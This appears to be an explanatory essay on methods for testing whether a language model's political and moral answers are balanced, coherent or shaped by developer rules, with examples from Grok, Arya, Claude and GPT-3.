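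A moderate average score doesn't show that a model is balanced, since opposite answers can cancel out. Testing for balance requires looking at each issue separately and checking whether people on both sides would recognise their own arguments in the model's replies.

### From "mixed" to "incoherent"

A mix of views can also be consistent, even if no person holds the same combination, as in the example of Ann, Ben and Cara. Suppose a model follows the principle that competent adults may do as they like if they harm nobody else. It would accept birth control, gay relations and doctor-assisted suicide, in line with the most common American answers. It would also accept changing one's gender, which most Americans reject. This profile is mixed, but all four answers follow from the same principle.

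The same principle seems to imply that polygamy between consenting adults is acceptable, a view few Americans hold. The invented model's answers condemned polygamy, so this principle alone can't explain them. They might also reflect an assumption that polygamy usually harms someone. A researcher could test that by asking again about a case in which nobody is harmed.

A model with uniform political views isn't necessarily coherent. Gab's Arya gave conservative answers to almost every question in the Brookings tests, but it often changed its answer when asked the same question again.

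### Principle, accident or topic-specific rule

A mixed profile can come from a general principle, accidents of training, or rules a developer adds for particular topics. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Test | General principle | Accident of training | Topic-specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the question without changing its meaning | same answer | answer may change | same answer, unless the new wording hides the topic |
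| Change a morally important detail | answer changes as the principle predicts | no predictable pattern | answer often stays the same |
| Ask about an unfamiliar issue | the principle predicts the answer | no clear prediction | the rule has no effect |
| Retrain the model on a different sample of text | similar answers | answers may change | similar answers if the rule stays |
| Inspect the developer's instructions and training records | the principle may appear | no stated reason for the answer | the rule should appear |

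A model that supports assisted dying because it values personal choice should stop supporting it when the patient is under pressure from relatives. A model that has only learned a stock answer about assisted dying might give the same answer in both cases. But accidents of training can also produce stable answers. GPT-3's changes to the texts it summarised followed predictable cultural patterns, though nobody had told it to make them. Rewording the question therefore can't rule out an accident on its own, and retraining on different text is a better test.

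Looking only at final answers can mislead researchers even when those answers are correct. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) measured both how well models followed organisations' decision processes and how often they reached the right result. In one area of work, models that scored very differently on following the process were about equally accurate. Two models could likewise have the same mixed profile for different reasons, and disagree when they face an unfamiliar case.

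Direct evidence that a developer has intervened is rare, but Brookings describes a likely example. In July 2025, a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Elon Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day's version named low birth rates instead. Because the change followed a complaint about one answer, it is more plausible that the company corrected Grok on that topic than that it gave Grok a new general principle. The public record doesn't show whether the company changed Grok's written instructions or trained it further.

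That distinction affects which tests can find a rule. Removing the written instructions would reveal a rule they contain, but not one that training has built into the model. When Pourdavood removed the instruction telling Claude it was completing a survey, Claude refused more often, but the values in its remaining answers didn't change. This suggests that the survey instruction hadn't produced those values, but it doesn't show whether they came from a principle, an accident or a rule. Outsiders can reword questions, change details and try unfamiliar issues on any public model, but they need the developer's help to retrain a commercial model or read its records. Under Vought's guidance, however, US agencies can ask sellers about a model's instructions, content filters and training.
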